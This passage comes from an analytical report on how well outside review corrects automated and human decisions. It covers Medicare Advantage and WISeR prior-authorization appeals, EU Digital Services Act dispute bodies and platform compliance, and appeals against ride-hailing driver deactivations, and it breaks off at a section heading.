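Bruch and colleagues assumed that the outside reviewer was right whenever it disagreed with the insurer. Bruch acknowledged to MedPage Today, in an article MHANYS republished, that reviewers may have received information the insurer never saw. Ayesha Rahim, another of the researchers, added that the kinds of cases that reach outside review may explain the overturn rate, and that the team could not tell without a comparison group. These caveats limit what the study can establish about insurers more than what it means for patients, because nearly half of those who pursued outside review got a better decision, whatever the reason.

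In New York, reviewers overturned 38% of denials in 2019 and 52.5% in 2025, while the annual number of cases rose from 4,128 to 9,805. If the additional appeals had been weaker, the overturn rate should have fallen. Insurers may be wrongly refusing more claims, but patients and doctors may also have learned to write better appeals, perhaps with AI tools, or the mix of treatments may have changed. Providers report more denials as insurers adopt algorithmic tools, according to Healthcare Dive, but the New York study did not investigate causes, so it cannot link the rise to AI.

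Differences between insurers need similar caution. Reviewers overturned about 36% of denials by MetroPlus and 85% by Centers Plan for Healthy Living. They overturned 78% of denials of home health care, so an insurer whose members need a lot of home care would look worse than one whose members mostly need prescriptions. A regulator could still use the figures to decide which insurers' files to examine first.

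### Winning and being refused again

A patient who wins an appeal over a shortened stay may have to win another within days, because the ruling restores coverage but does not stop the insurer from sending a new notice that ends it. *Policymakers Must Address Premature Terminations of Coverage by Medicare Advantage Plans* (Lipschutz, 2026) describes an 80-year-old UnitedHealth member who filed more than ten appeals while trying to walk again after a hip operation. Lipschutz works for the Center for Medicare Advocacy, which helps patients bring such appeals and therefore sees the worst cases.

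Acentra's figures suggest these cases are not isolated. In the Medicare Advantage cases it reviewed, 27% of the notices ending coverage were repeats within the same stay, and one patient received 12 after winning earlier appeals. Acentra's chief medical officer said insurers often just repeated the denials every week. When patients appealed the repeats, the reviewers disagreed with the insurer 77% of the time. Acentra also reported that 92% of patients still needed skilled care when the notice arrived. Overall, it decided 48% of appeals in the patient's favor, which is hard to reconcile with the 92% unless that figure describes a narrower group.

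Mrs S, an 82-year-old in Connecticut with multiple sclerosis and a broken leg, got her first denial notice seven days into a facility stay that her doctors expected to last at least eight weeks. She appealed that denial and five more over the next six weeks, spending about 20 hours a week on the appeals, according to Lipschutz. After the last denial she left the facility. Her pressure wounds worsened, and surgeons had to amputate her leg. Lipschutz does not claim that software made any of these decisions.

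A successful appeal against an insurer may not protect the patient for even a week. This is a narrower protection than in Robodebt, where tribunal members could not make a ruling apply to the next person with the same kind of debt. Since January 2025, CMS has told insurers to state what has changed in the patient's condition if they end coverage again after losing an appeal and the patient appeals again. Lipschutz wants that duty written into regulation, with escalating penalties, and a ban on new termination notices for at least 14 days after a successful appeal. CMS asked for comments on a longer protected period when it proposed new rules for 2024, but did not adopt one. A 14-day ban would cost insurers money when a patient recovers quickly. But an insurer that has just lost an appeal has little claim to the benefit of the doubt, and it could still ask for an exception if it can point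 to a recovery.

### Why so few people appeal

In the Commonwealth Fund's 2025 survey of 4,589 privately insured adults under 65, 21% reported that an insurer had denied care a doctor recommended for them or a family member in the past year. About half of them challenged the decision. Many of the others thought a challenge would make no difference, doubted they had a right to appeal, or did not know whom to contact.

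The survey's figure of half is far higher than the 1% for marketplace claims or the 11.5% for Medicare Advantage denials. The survey counts people, while the other figures count individual claims or denials, so a patient may remember one important refusal and never notice several small ones. Some respondents may also have counted a complaint by phone as a challenge.

People know even less about outside review. In a 2023 KFF survey, only 40% of consumers believed they had a legal right to appeal to a government agency or an independent medical expert. The share was 58% among people with Medicare but 34% among those with marketplace plans, who have to apply for outside review themselves.

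About four in five Medicare Advantage appeals succeed, so patients with that coverage are usually mistaken if they think appealing is pointless. Marketplace patients have more reason to think so. But many patients can only guess at their chance of winning, and insurers do not have to state their overturn rate in the denial letter.

Even people who know their rights can give up because appealing takes so much effort. Sally, a woman in her 40s in a Commonwealth Fund focus group, described being passed between people who did not call back for days. Nearly 80% of those who had received an answer after challenging a refusal to approve treatment had waited at least two weeks for it. A physician told MedPAC about a nervous patient with a lung mass who arrived for a scan and learned that her insurer had denied it. She did not return for eight months. If nobody appealed on her behalf, her case appears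 in the statistics only as an unchallenged denial.

The share of Medicare Advantage denials that were appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, when it ranged from 1.6% at Kaiser to 19.9% at CVS Health. Automatic forwarding doesn't cover the 88.5% of denials that weren't appealed in 2024, because it starts only after someone asks the insurer to reconsider. Forwarding some unappealed denials as well would show how many of them were wrong, without requiring patients to appeal.

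### The nH Predict lawsuit

The families suing UnitedHealth over nH Predict treat an overturn rate as an error rate. They allege that the program is wrong 90% of the time, based on their claim that patients win more than 90% of appeals. They also allege that only about 0.2% of policyholders appeal. If both the reversal rate and the appeal rate were right, insurers would have reversed fewer than two denials in a thousand, and the families would have no evidence about the rest.

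HHS OIG has since published firmer figures for naviHealth, finding that 97% of its appealed denials were reversed. It also found that 18% of nursing-facility denials overall were appealed, far more than the 0.2% in the complaint. But OIG studied requests for admission, whereas the two patients in the lawsuit were already receiving care when UnitedHealth stopped paying for it. nH Predict estimates how long a patient will need care, so appeals against shortened stays would be better evidence. Acentra's 48% comes from such appeals, but it covers every insurer in its states and does not show which cases involved nH Predict.

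In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed several of the families' claims but let them sue for breach of contract. UnitedHealth's plan documents had told members that clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions, and the families argue that software made them instead. UnitedHealth denies this. The March 2026 order to hand over documents came before any court had ruled on who or what made the decisions. Those documents could link individual predictions to individual denials, which the appeal statistics do not. The allegations in the separate suit against Humana have also yet to be tested at trial.

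### WISeR, Medicare's own experiment

Until recently, traditional Medicare rarely required doctors to get approval before treating someone, a process called prior authorization. On 1 January 2026, CMS extended prior authorization in six states (Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington) under a pilot called the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model. It covers services that CMS considers vulnerable to fraud or overuse, such as skin substitutes, implanted nerve stimulators and spinal steroid injections. Private technology companies review the requests, and CMS invited them to use AI.

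WISeR vendors can earn a share of what Medicare saves when it does not pay a claim. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that their pay depends on "requests that did not result in a paid claim", according to Hanson's *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*. Ruth's insurer also gains from refusing, but it has members who can leave and a star rating to protect, whereas a WISeR vendor's customer is the government.

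#### No appeal before treatment

If a doctor in Ohio wants to give a patient a steroid injection and the vendor says no, the doctor can send the request again with more evidence or ask to discuss it with a clinician, but cannot yet appeal formally. The ordinary Medicare appeals become available only if the doctor gives the injection anyway, bills Medicare and has the claim denied. Many doctors will not work on those terms, and the patient may have to promise to pay if the appeal fails.

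This weakens one of the pilot's main safeguards. A vendor loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal, which ought to discourage careless refusals. But an appeal requires a claim, and there is a claim only if someone risks the cost of the treatment. If the doctor gives up after the refusal, nobody can appeal and the vendor keeps its payment.

Few people may get that far, judging by traditional Medicare's older and smaller prior authorization schemes. In 2022 patients and providers appealed 6.4% of denials under those schemes and won 28.7% of the appeals, according to KFF. Appeals reversed fewer than 2% of all the denials, compared with 9% in Medicare Advantage in 2024.

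#### The defence and the results so far

According to The Dispute Index's *EFF challenges Medicare's WISeR safeguards; CMS cites clinician review* (2026), CMS replies that clinicians, not software, decide when to recommend against payment, and that the pilot does not change what Medicare covers. A human clinician must review every denial. If vendors follow this rule, software cannot deny payment on its own, but research on automation bias gives reason to doubt that clinicians will catch most of the software's mistakes, especially when their employer earns more from a denial.

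Federal health officials also argue that prior authorization reduces fraud and contains costs (Tahir, 2026, *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays*). Some evidence supports the claim about costs. A study by Hannah Neprash and Michael Barnett, summarised in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026), compared the six states with others over the pilot's first six months. Spinal steroid injections fell by about 15% and the other targeted services by about 20%, with no significant change in services outside the pilot. Experts regard most of the targeted services as low-value care, so much of the reduction may be welcome. But the study counted procedures for all patients, not only those with Medicare. It also did not establish how many of the missing procedures patients needed, and nobody can appeal when a doctor abandons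 a treatment.

Doctors and patients told Tahir of errors and red tape, and one description of the trial was "horrendous". The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued CMS for records and released about 1,000 pages in September 2026. Cohen (2026) writes for the EFF in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* that the records document widespread delays and denials, and reports of patient harm. Reports like these show that problems occurred but not how common they were.

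A second batch, which became public on 27 October, contains CMS's letters to the vendors. According to Hanson, CMS challenged four of the six vendors between January and March over backlogs, missing paperwork and patterns of denials that it questioned. The letters are evidence that CMS was monitoring the vendors and was prepared to demand corrections, but also that serious problems appeared within weeks at most of the companies it had chosen. The public learned of the letters seven months later, and only because the EFF had sued.

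Senate Democrats tried to end the WISeR pilot in July, but the Senate rejected the attempt along party lines (Olsen, 2026, *Senate Republicans kill bid to end Medicare prior authorization pilot*). The pilot was still running in November 2026, and CMS plans to continue it until the end of 2031.

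## How well does outside review of social media decisions work?

People in the EU can take a social media platform's decision to an outside body at no cost. When that body sees the disputed post, it disagrees with the platform in more than half of cases. But platforms often fail to send the material, especially in disputes about suspended accounts, and they do not have to carry out the ruling. Many users therefore get no remedy even when the body rules in their favor.

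Social media decisions are easier to challenge in one way than job and loan decisions, because platforms publish rules about what people may post. An outside reviewer can hold a platform to those rules without deciding what it ought to allow. Both software and people apply the rules, and the figures below don't separate their decisions.

### Article 21 of the Digital Services Act

Article 21 of the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's 2022 law on online platforms, lets users take a dispute to an out-of-court dispute settlement body that a national regulator has certified. The text published by the Council of the EU gives this right to people whose posts, accounts or earnings a platform has restricted, and to people who reported a post that the platform left up. Small platforms are exempt.

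A regulator can certify a body for up to five years at a time. The body must be independent of platforms and users, including financially, and must have relevant expertise and fair rules. It may not pay its members according to how they decide. The regulator must withdraw the certificate if the body stops meeting these conditions. Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, certified Appeals Centre Europe, a company in Dublin, until September 2029, according to the regulator's *Out-of-court dispute settlement bodies*. There were eleven certified bodies by September 2026, according to *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* (Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei, 2026).

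Users can choose any certified body that handles their kind of dispute. Appeals Centre Europe applies the platforms' own rules, with reference to human rights, and does not decide whether a post is illegal. Impress Dispute Resolutions (2026) began hearing disputes about illegal content in September.

The body has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 if the dispute is highly complex. Users pay nothing or a nominal fee. If the user wins, the platform pays the body's fees. The platform normally pays even if it wins, because the user has to reimburse it only if they clearly acted in bad faith.

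Both sides must "engage, in good faith" with the body, but it cannot impose a binding settlement. A platform may refuse to take part if a dispute about the same post on the same grounds has already been resolved. The user can go to court at any stage.

Article 21 covers complaints the platform has already rejected, but its wording is not limited to them. In an interview with Jahangir (2025) in *What We Can Learn from the First Digital Services Act Out-of-Court Dispute*, Thomas Hughes, chief executive of Appeals Centre Europe, said users should try the platform first.

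### A photograph on Facebook

In December 2025 a photographer in Czechia who takes artistic nudes disputed Facebook's removal of a photo. The case appears in Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* for April 2025 to March 2026.

A dispute starts with a short online form. The Centre's staff check that the case is within their remit and then ask the platform for the content, because they cannot otherwise see posts that are no longer online. In this case, they obtained the photo and checked it against the rules of Meta, which owns Facebook. The photo showed a nude person with both nipples blurred, which Meta's rules allowed. The Centre told Meta to restore the photo but show it only to adults, and sent the ruling to both sides. Meta put the photo back in March 2026, about three months after the photographer asked for help.

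If Meta had not sent the photo within 30 days, the Centre could have ruled for the photographer by default, without seeing the photo. Meta could then have refused to restore it, arguing that nobody had found anything wrong with the removal. Hughes says the Centre makes default decisions so that cases do not drag on until the legal deadline.

### Reviewed and default decisions

Most of the Centre's decisions are default decisions. In the year to March 2026, it received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made 10,285 decisions. After seeing the content, it overturned the platform's decision in 1,714 cases and upheld it in 1,193. The other 7,378 were default decisions.

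Users won 59% of the 2,907 cases in which a reviewer saw the content. The figure rises to 88% (9,092 of 10,285) if defaults, where the platform failed to send anything, count as wins. Only the 59% is evidence about the quality of the platforms' decisions, because the 88% mostly reflects how often platforms defaulted.

| What the user wanted | Eligible disputes | Cases reviewed with the content | Overturned after review | Default decisions |
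|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their account back | More than 5,000 | Fewer than 150 | 35% | About 5,000 |
| Their own post back | About 2,000 | Nearly 600 | 52% | About 1,200 |
| Someone else's post taken down | Nearly 5,000 | More than 2,100 | 63% | About 1,100 |

(The default figure for accounts is an estimate, made by subtracting the other two from the total. The table leaves out a small number of disputes about pages and groups.)

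The Centre can often review a post that is still online without the platform's help, because it can follow a link to it. This is why nearly three quarters of the cases it reviewed were about posts that platforms had left up. The 59% figure therefore mainly reflects users who wanted someone else's post removed, and is much weaker evidence about people who lost their own posts or accounts.

The 59% is also not an error rate, because the reviewed cases were not a random sample. Three campaign groups, from Slovakia, Poland and Belgium, brought more than 1,000 of them, and the Centre agreed with the groups 68% of the time. Such groups look for posts that they believe break the rules, so a random sample of posts that platforms had left up would probably contain far fewer violations.

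#### The person who wrote the post

Hughes told Jahangir in October 2025 that the Centre's reviewed cases were evenly split between keeping posts off the platform and restoring them. He cited this as evidence against the accusation, common among US critics, that the DSA is a tool of censorship. In the figures to March 2026, roughly four in five of the reviewed rulings against platforms called for a post to be removed. This does not prove censorship, because the Centre was applying the platforms' own rules, and the default decisions mostly favoured people who wanted something restored.

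Outside review can be unfair to the author of a post. When the person who reported a post disputes the platform's decision to leave it up, the parties are that person and the platform, so the author may have no say. If the platform removes the post after the ruling, the author can start a new dispute, but the platform might refuse to take part because a body has already ruled on the same post and the same grounds. A regulator should make clear that platforms cannot refuse for this reason when the author was not heard in the first dispute.

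#### More recent figures, and a second body

Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes between October 2025 and September 2026 and overturned 74% of the decisions it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). Six months of this period overlap with the earlier one, so adding the totals would count some disputes twice.

The rise in the overturn rate from 59% to 74% may reflect a change in the types of cases. Fraud and scams became the largest source of eligible disputes from April 2026, and the Centre had already been overturning 80% of decisions to leave suspected scams online, though in only 45 cases. A larger share of scam cases would raise the overall rate even if the platforms' decisions were as good as before.

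User Rights, a dispute body in Berlin, also found against platforms less often in full reviews than across all the cases it concluded. It received 8,749 cases in 2025 and declared 4,281 of them inadmissible. It found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of the cases it concluded, but in 72.1% of those that received a substantive legal review. These figures come from *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement*, by Eder, Russo and colleagues. Two of the five contributors work for User Rights, which has an interest in showing that its work is useful. The other three work for Tremau, which sells content moderation software and advice and has an interest in showing that platforms need better systems.

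User Rights in Berlin also often lacked evidence. In disputes about restricted content where the platform should have supplied the necessary information, User Rights made 66% of its decisions without it. It decided nearly all of these cases in the user's favor.

### Suspended accounts

Someone who loses an account may lose years of photos, contact with friends and a source of income. Appeals Centre Europe began accepting disputes about account suspensions in June 2025, and these quickly became its largest category of dispute. By March 2026, the centre had received more than 14,000 of them. Slightly more than 5,000 were within its remit, and it could review the content in fewer than 150.

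Of every 1,000 people who asked the Centre to look at a suspension, about ten got a real review, and three or four of those won. Roughly 350 more got a default decision. Most of the rest had cases outside the Centre's remit or had not supplied enough information.

Surprisingly, the Centre does not handle hacked accounts or impersonation. Appeals Centre Europe's *New EU Digital Right* explains that the Centre cannot review decisions about how an account behaved, rather than what it posted. A person whom a platform's software mistook for a spam bot would probably have to appeal elsewhere.

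When a suspension is eligible, the Centre asks the platform for the last post that supposedly broke the rules. Platforms sometimes reply that they cannot find it, even though the user has supplied all the details the platforms agreed were necessary. Sometimes they send only the user's short profile biography. They have also argued that suspensions for repeatedly sharing prohibited material fall outside Article 21, which the Centre disputes. Meta accounted for most of the missing content, supplying it in fewer than 100 of more than 4,600 eligible disputes over Facebook and Instagram accounts.

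Eder and colleagues partly excuse the platforms, saying that some store their moderation records in separate systems and struggle to trace a decision from start to finish. This is believable, but it also raises concerns about the platforms' own reviews. The DSA requires qualified staff to supervise decisions on internal complaints. If Meta cannot find the post that led to a ban, it is hard to see how its staff could have properly checked the ban.

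The Centre overturned about a third of the suspensions it reviewed. The share of all suspensions that are unjustified may be higher, because the platforms determined which posts the Centre saw and may have found it easier to send the clearest violations.

### The platforms' replies

YouTube has defended its refusal to share user data with the Centre on privacy grounds. It said that the Centre had not put in place "the privacy safeguards necessary" and that YouTube would send none without a GDPR-compliant agreement, according to Courthouse News' *EU watchdog overturns social media giants in most user appeals* (2025). It added that creators could still use YouTube's own appeals system. By August 2025 YouTube had sent the Centre nothing, and the Centre had decided only 29 of 343 eligible YouTube disputes, according to Dawn's *YouTube, platforms not cooperating enough on EU content disputes*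 (2025).

Hughes called this reply "disingenuous and misleading". He said that the Centre complied with the GDPR, that it had spent almost a year talking to YouTube, and that Meta, TikTok and Pinterest had signed data-sharing agreements much sooner.

YouTube's concern has some basis. A removed video may show people who never agreed to let a company in Dublin watch it, and a dispute body that handles thousands of cases will accumulate a lot of sensitive material. But an agreement is the normal way to deal with this, and YouTube signed one between October 2025 and March 2026. Even so, the Centre asked Google, YouTube's owner, for more than 850 pieces of content between October 2025 and September 2026 and received two. Some of those requests may have come before the agreement, but that cannot explain why the Centre received so few.

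Meta has given less explanation. It did not immediately respond to Courthouse News in October 2025, and a later MyJoyOnline story on Appeals Centre Europe's figures said only that Meta "has been contacted for comment". The Centre reported in November 2026 that Meta had become somewhat better at sending content in suspension cases.

On 30 November 2026, the European Commission made a set of Meta's commitments legally binding (The Brussels Times, *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation*, 2026). Meta has four months to simplify how users report illegal posts and challenge its decisions. For example, people should be able to reach the reporting tool within two clicks, instead of the 11 to 20 previously needed. These changes should help users complain to Meta itself, but Ströbele Romero (2026) points out in *Meta bessert oberflächlich nach* that they let Meta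 avoid a possible fine while unjustified account suspensions remain unsolved.

### Do platforms carry out the rulings?

Often nobody outside the platform knows whether it carried out a reviewer's decision. Appeals Centre Europe, for example, does not receive consistent information about what happens after it rules. In the cases from the three campaign groups, it sent platforms more than 1,000 decisions and knows of only a handful that they implemented. In the other cases, the platforms rejected the ruling or did not respond.

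In March 2026, International Media Support, a media development organisation, submitted a dispute about a TikTok video in which someone had used AI to change a newsreader's words about Russian missile attacks on Ukraine. The Centre found that this broke TikTok's own rules on AI-generated content, but the video was still online in mid-April. The Centre also ruled against Meta in all 20 cases it had reviewed about racist comments posted around a Champions League match, but several of the comments stayed on Instagram.

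User Rights systematically asks platforms what they did, so its figures are more informative. It calculates that platforms ended up handling the content as it recommended in 64.9% of cases in 2025. The rate was close to 90% at TikTok and around 13% at Meta.

These figures include cases that the platform corrected before any ruling and cases that it won, so they don't show the share of adverse rulings that each platform obeyed. Suppose a platform faces 100 disputes. It corrects 50 decisions early, wins 20 and loses 30, and it carries out 20 of the rulings it lost. Its figure would be 90%, but it would have obeyed only 67% of the rulings against it.

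- The platform's handling matches the body's view in 90 cases (50 + 20 + 20), or 90%.
- The user gets the desired result in 70 cases (50 + 20), or 70%.
- The platform obeys 20 of the 30 rulings against it, or 67%.

On the second of these measures, which User Rights also publishes, users got what they wanted in 69% of cases at TikTok, 53% at LinkedIn and less than 7% at Meta. The invented platform therefore looks much like TikTok, though other combinations could produce the same percentages. Meta's result is bad on either measure. It may be low partly because Meta gives little weight to default decisions, but Meta could avoid many of those by sending the content.

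These figures still come from a dispute body reporting on its own work. Article 24 of the DSA requires platforms to publish the share of rulings they implement, which could provide a check. Regulators have a further reason to compare the two sets of figures, because the DSA lists carrying out such rulings as one way for the largest platforms to reduce the risks they create.

HateAid, a German organisation that campaigns against online abuse, tested the system from the user's side between April 2024 and July 2025. It reported 301 posts that its lawyers thought were very probably illegal, made 134 internal complaints and took 50 cases to four dispute bodies, according to its submission to the German parliament's lobbying register (HateAid, 2025). It found "serious deficiencies" in how the largest platforms applied the new rules. HateAid chose the posts itself and describes its results as qualitative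 patterns, so they cannot show how common those deficiencies are. But unlike the dispute bodies, it followed complaints from the first report onwards.

### Thousands of disputes, millions of complaints

Outside review handles a tiny fraction of contested decisions. According to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026), users challenged 165 million moderation decisions through platforms' own complaint systems in the DSA's first two years, and platforms reversed 30% of them, almost 50 million. Users made an average of about 82 million of these challenges a year, while Appeals Centre Europe and User Rights together received about 33,000 disputes in a year, including those they turned away. That is one outside dispute for roughly every 2,500 internal ones. The periods do not match exactly and other bodies also hear cases,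 but outside review's share would still be tiny if those bodies were included.

Internal review therefore corrects far more mistakes than outside bodies could. The 30% is not surprising, because restoring a photo costs a platform little, whereas a health insurer that reverses itself may have to pay for weeks of care. But platforms left about 115 million contested decisions in place. If 1% of those were wrong, platforms failed to correct more than a million mistakes.

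Many users do not know that they can take a dispute to an outside body. The DSA requires platforms to tell them, both when restricting a post and when rejecting a complaint. Hughes told Jahangir that the quality of this information was the biggest reason the Centre received many disputes about some platforms and few about others. In the same interview, Paddy Leerssen, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, suggested that far more people would take that step if they could do so with one click. A dispute body's caseload is a poor guide to which platform makes the most mistakes, because a platform that hides the appeal route will draw fewer disputes than one that advertises it.

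Shavell's analysis suggests that outside bodies could improve even decisions they never see. Eder and colleagues add that platforms could save fees by correcting mistakes before users take them outside. User Rights reports that platforms reversed their decisions at the start of the process in 35.8% of completed cases, though the rate was more than half at one platform and only about 2% at another. But if a platform can ignore the final ruling, the fee may be the only real penalty for losing.

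### How many of these decisions did AI make?

There is no reliable figure for AI decisions alone, because neither Appeals Centre Europe's results nor the published User Rights figures separate them from decisions made by simpler software or people. The Centre's examples include satire that automated systems removed and hate speech in Slovak that either automated filters missed or platforms never assessed. These examples show that software can remove acceptable posts and miss harmful ones, but not how often it makes such mistakes compared with human moderators.

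The information needed for a better answer should already exist, because the DSA requires platforms that restrict a post or account to state whether they used automated means to detect the content or make the decision. A similar duty applies when they reject a report of illegal content. Dispute bodies could ask users to upload these notices, then publish separate overturn rates for cases with and without automation. Even a yes or no would be useful, although it would not distinguish a modern AI model from a list of banned words.

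The internal complaint stage makes it harder to separate AI errors from human ones, because platforms are not allowed to decide these complaints by automated means alone. If software removes a photo and an employee rejects the complaint, an outside body that restores the photo is correcting both the software's original mistake and the employee's failure to fix it. Counting the case as only an AI error or only a human error would leave out one of these mistakes.

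### Meta's Oversight Board

A one-time grant from the Meta-funded Oversight Board Trust paid for the launch of Appeals Centre Europe, which now charges platforms a fee for each case, according to RTÉ's *Increase in complaints to Dublin-based social media appeals body*. The Centre says it is independent of Meta, and its sharp criticism of the company supports this. Sullivan and colleagues argue that the current fees encourage dispute bodies to handle many cases rather than to handle them well, though they also call for research to test this.

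The trust exists mainly to fund the Oversight Board, which Meta created to review its moderation decisions. The board took its first cases in 2020 and describes itself as a "global deliberative body of experts" in content moderation and human rights. It works very differently from the Article 21 bodies.

| | Appeals Centre Europe | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
| Which platforms? | Several, including Meta's | Meta's only |
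| Which cases? | All that are eligible | A small selection |
| Who pays? | The platform in each dispute | Meta, through a trust |
| Must the platform carry out a ruling on a post? | No | Yes, unless that would break the law |
| Can it advise on policy? | Its rulings cover individual disputes | Yes, but Meta can reject the advice |

Users can normally ask the Oversight Board for a review once they have exhausted Meta's own appeals, and Meta can also refer cases. The Board picks cases that raise difficult or widespread problems and rules on far fewer than one in a thousand of the appeals it receives. Most people whose posts Meta wrongly removes therefore get no direct help from the Board.

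In the cases it selects, the Board has more power than an Article 21 body. Meta has promised to obey its rulings on individual posts, and to apply them to identical posts in the same context where it is technically and operationally able to. Robodebt's tribunal had no such power to extend its rulings to other cases. The Board can also recommend changes to Meta's rules. Meta must respond publicly to these recommendations but need not adopt them.

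The Board's policy role is limited. In January 2025 Meta announced major changes to its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. That April the Board criticised Meta for announcing the changes hastily and outside its usual procedure, but could not reverse them.

The Board could hardly serve as a certified dispute body in the EU while Meta funds it, because Article 21 requires financial independence from platforms. Its authority also rests on Meta's voluntary commitments. Meta could withdraw them or eventually stop funding the Board, but it cannot opt out of Article 21 while it runs Facebook and Instagram in the EU.

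## What routes do workers and students have?

Ride-hailing drivers in Washington State can appeal many removals from an app to someone outside the company. App workers elsewhere usually have to rely on the company's own review or go to court. Students in England, Wales and Australia can complain to an ombudsman for free. The ombudsman can question how a university handled an accusation of cheating but has much less scope to decide whether the student cheated.

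Without the software's output, an accusation of fraud or cheating is harder to review than a refusal like Ruth's, because that output may be the main evidence against the person.

### Drivers locked out of an app

Deactivation is companies' term for blocking a worker's account, temporarily or permanently. Suppose fraud software flags a driver's long detour around a closed bridge as an attempt to inflate the fare. The company doesn't know about the bridge, and the driver, not knowing what set off the alert, has no reason to mention it. A short conversation could settle the matter if the company has someone for the driver to talk to.

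Simet and Bacciarelli (2026) report in *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* that nearly a third of the Texas platform workers surveyed by Human Rights Watch said an algorithm had deactivated their accounts at least once. Nearly half of those workers, or slightly fewer than one in six respondents, were later cleared. These figures are self-reported, and workers cannot always tell whether software or a person made the decision.

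#### The Amsterdam rulings

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled in three cases against Uber and a rival, Ola. One concerned four drivers whom Uber had deactivated, and the others concerned access to data for six Uber drivers and three Ola drivers, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. WageIndicator's *April 2023* quotes Uber as accusing the six of "having engaged in fraud or activities that may otherwise harm Uber", an accusation too vague for anyone to answer.

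Uber argued that its decisions were not "solely" automated, and so fell outside Article 22 of the GDPR, because staff had checked the software's findings. A lower court had accepted this argument, but the appeal court found that the checks were "not… much more than a purely symbolic act", according to Turner (2023). Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023) reports that the court also held that Uber could not use trade secrets to withhold information needed to explain the decisions.

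The court treated several other things as automated decisions, including the fraud probability scores the companies assigned to drivers. A driver can therefore ask how the score works as well as why the company closed the account.

But the drivers did not get a prompt answer after winning. In October 2023 the District Court of Amsterdam found that Uber had still not properly explained why it dismissed two of them, from the UK and Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 for this failure, plus €4,000 for each further day of delay (Faragher 2023, *Uber fined after ‘robo-firing’ drivers*). The drivers' union says the judge questioned whether Uber was deliberately withholding information to protect its business (ADCU, *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*). A good explanation can help a driver show that there was no fraud, but someone still has to decide whether fraud occurred.

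#### The Dutch regulator's fine

In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 over other deactivations. It found that no human took part when Uber suspended drivers for suspected fraud, or suspended or permanently removed them for low customer ratings, according to *Automated decisions* (2026) by CNIL, the French data protection authority, which worked on the case. Uber is appealing. *Meaningful Human Involvement Is Not A Rubber Stamp* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Uber says people are now involved in these decisions and drivers can challenge them.

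The fine is large enough to make other platforms put people in charge of deactivations. It does much less for the more than 170 drivers behind the original 2020 complaint to CNIL, because they waited six years and a fine does not reopen an account or replace lost earnings.

### The Platform Work Directive

The European Union's Platform Work Directive of 2024 requires a human to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. This removes the argument over whether human checks on these most serious decisions are merely token. Platforms must also give the people who oversee automated decisions the training and authority to override them, and may not punish them for doing so. That protection is unusual, and it is valuable because a reviewer who fears dismissal for reinstating too many drivers is unlikely to be fair.

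The driver who took the detour would get written reasons by the day the suspension took effect, and a contact person to discuss them with. The driver or a representative could then ask for a review, and the platform would have two weeks to reply in writing. If the decision infringed the driver's rights, the platform would have to correct it or, if that was impossible, pay adequate compensation. It would also have to prevent similar decisions, if necessary by changing the system or no longer using it. Few appeal rights in other laws include a duty to prevent similar decisions.

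The platform must correct an infringing decision within two weeks of making it, but it has two weeks from the worker's request for a review to answer. A worker who asks for a review ten days after a suspension might therefore get the answer after the deadline for correcting the suspension.

The platform carries out this review itself. Article 18 separately requires countries to provide "timely, effective and impartial dispute resolution" when a platform infringes rights under the directive. A country could comply by setting up an arbitration service or by using its existing courts. Those courts must at least be able to make platforms disclose relevant evidence, including confidential material. However, the directive's rights here are mainly rights to reasons, human decisions and review. If a properly trained employee wrongly judges a driver to be a fraudster and gives full written reasons,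 the driver might need to rely on national employment or contract law instead.

#### Four countries on time

Countries had until 2 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Only Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia did so, according to Haász (2026) in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre*. Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had adopted parts of it, and about ten other countries had finished consultations or published work plans. The day before the deadline, Simet and Bacciarelli counted eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, that had not published a draft. Unions warn that some governments plan to weaken existing labour laws, according to Stawiska (2026) in *Only four EU countries met the deadline*.

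The delay matters because workers generally cannot enforce an EU directive against a private company until their country has adopted it. A courier in Berlin therefore cannot yet use the directive's two-week review, but can still use the GDPR and cite the Amsterdam court's reasoning, which a German court may find persuasive.

### Arbitration for drivers in Seattle and Washington State

The City of Seattle (2020) planned an independent non-profit centre that would give ride-hailing drivers free, skilled representation before a neutral arbitrator. According to *Deactivation with and without Representation*, a study of about 1,400 deactivation cases up to January 2023, the scheme began in July 2021 and was the first in the United States to give these drivers a legal right to challenge deactivations through arbitration.

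About 80% of the drivers who got help through the centre returned to their apps, according to The Columbian's *UW study finds racial bias in rideshare driver deactivations*. Uber and Lyft can reinstate a driver before any hearing, so this figure doesn't show how often arbitrators overruled them. Drivers with strong cases may also have been more likely to seek help. The figure doesn't measure AI errors either, because the companies also removed drivers over background checks and driving records, which outside firms processed.

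But 80% is high enough to suggest that many of these drivers should not have lost their accounts for long. The median suspension among drivers who got their accounts back was 111 days. A driver who usually earned $800 a week through the app would have lost about $12,700 in that time. An arbitrator who restores the account after 16 weeks corrects the decision, but most of the harm remains unless the company also pays for the lost work.

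#### The statewide scheme

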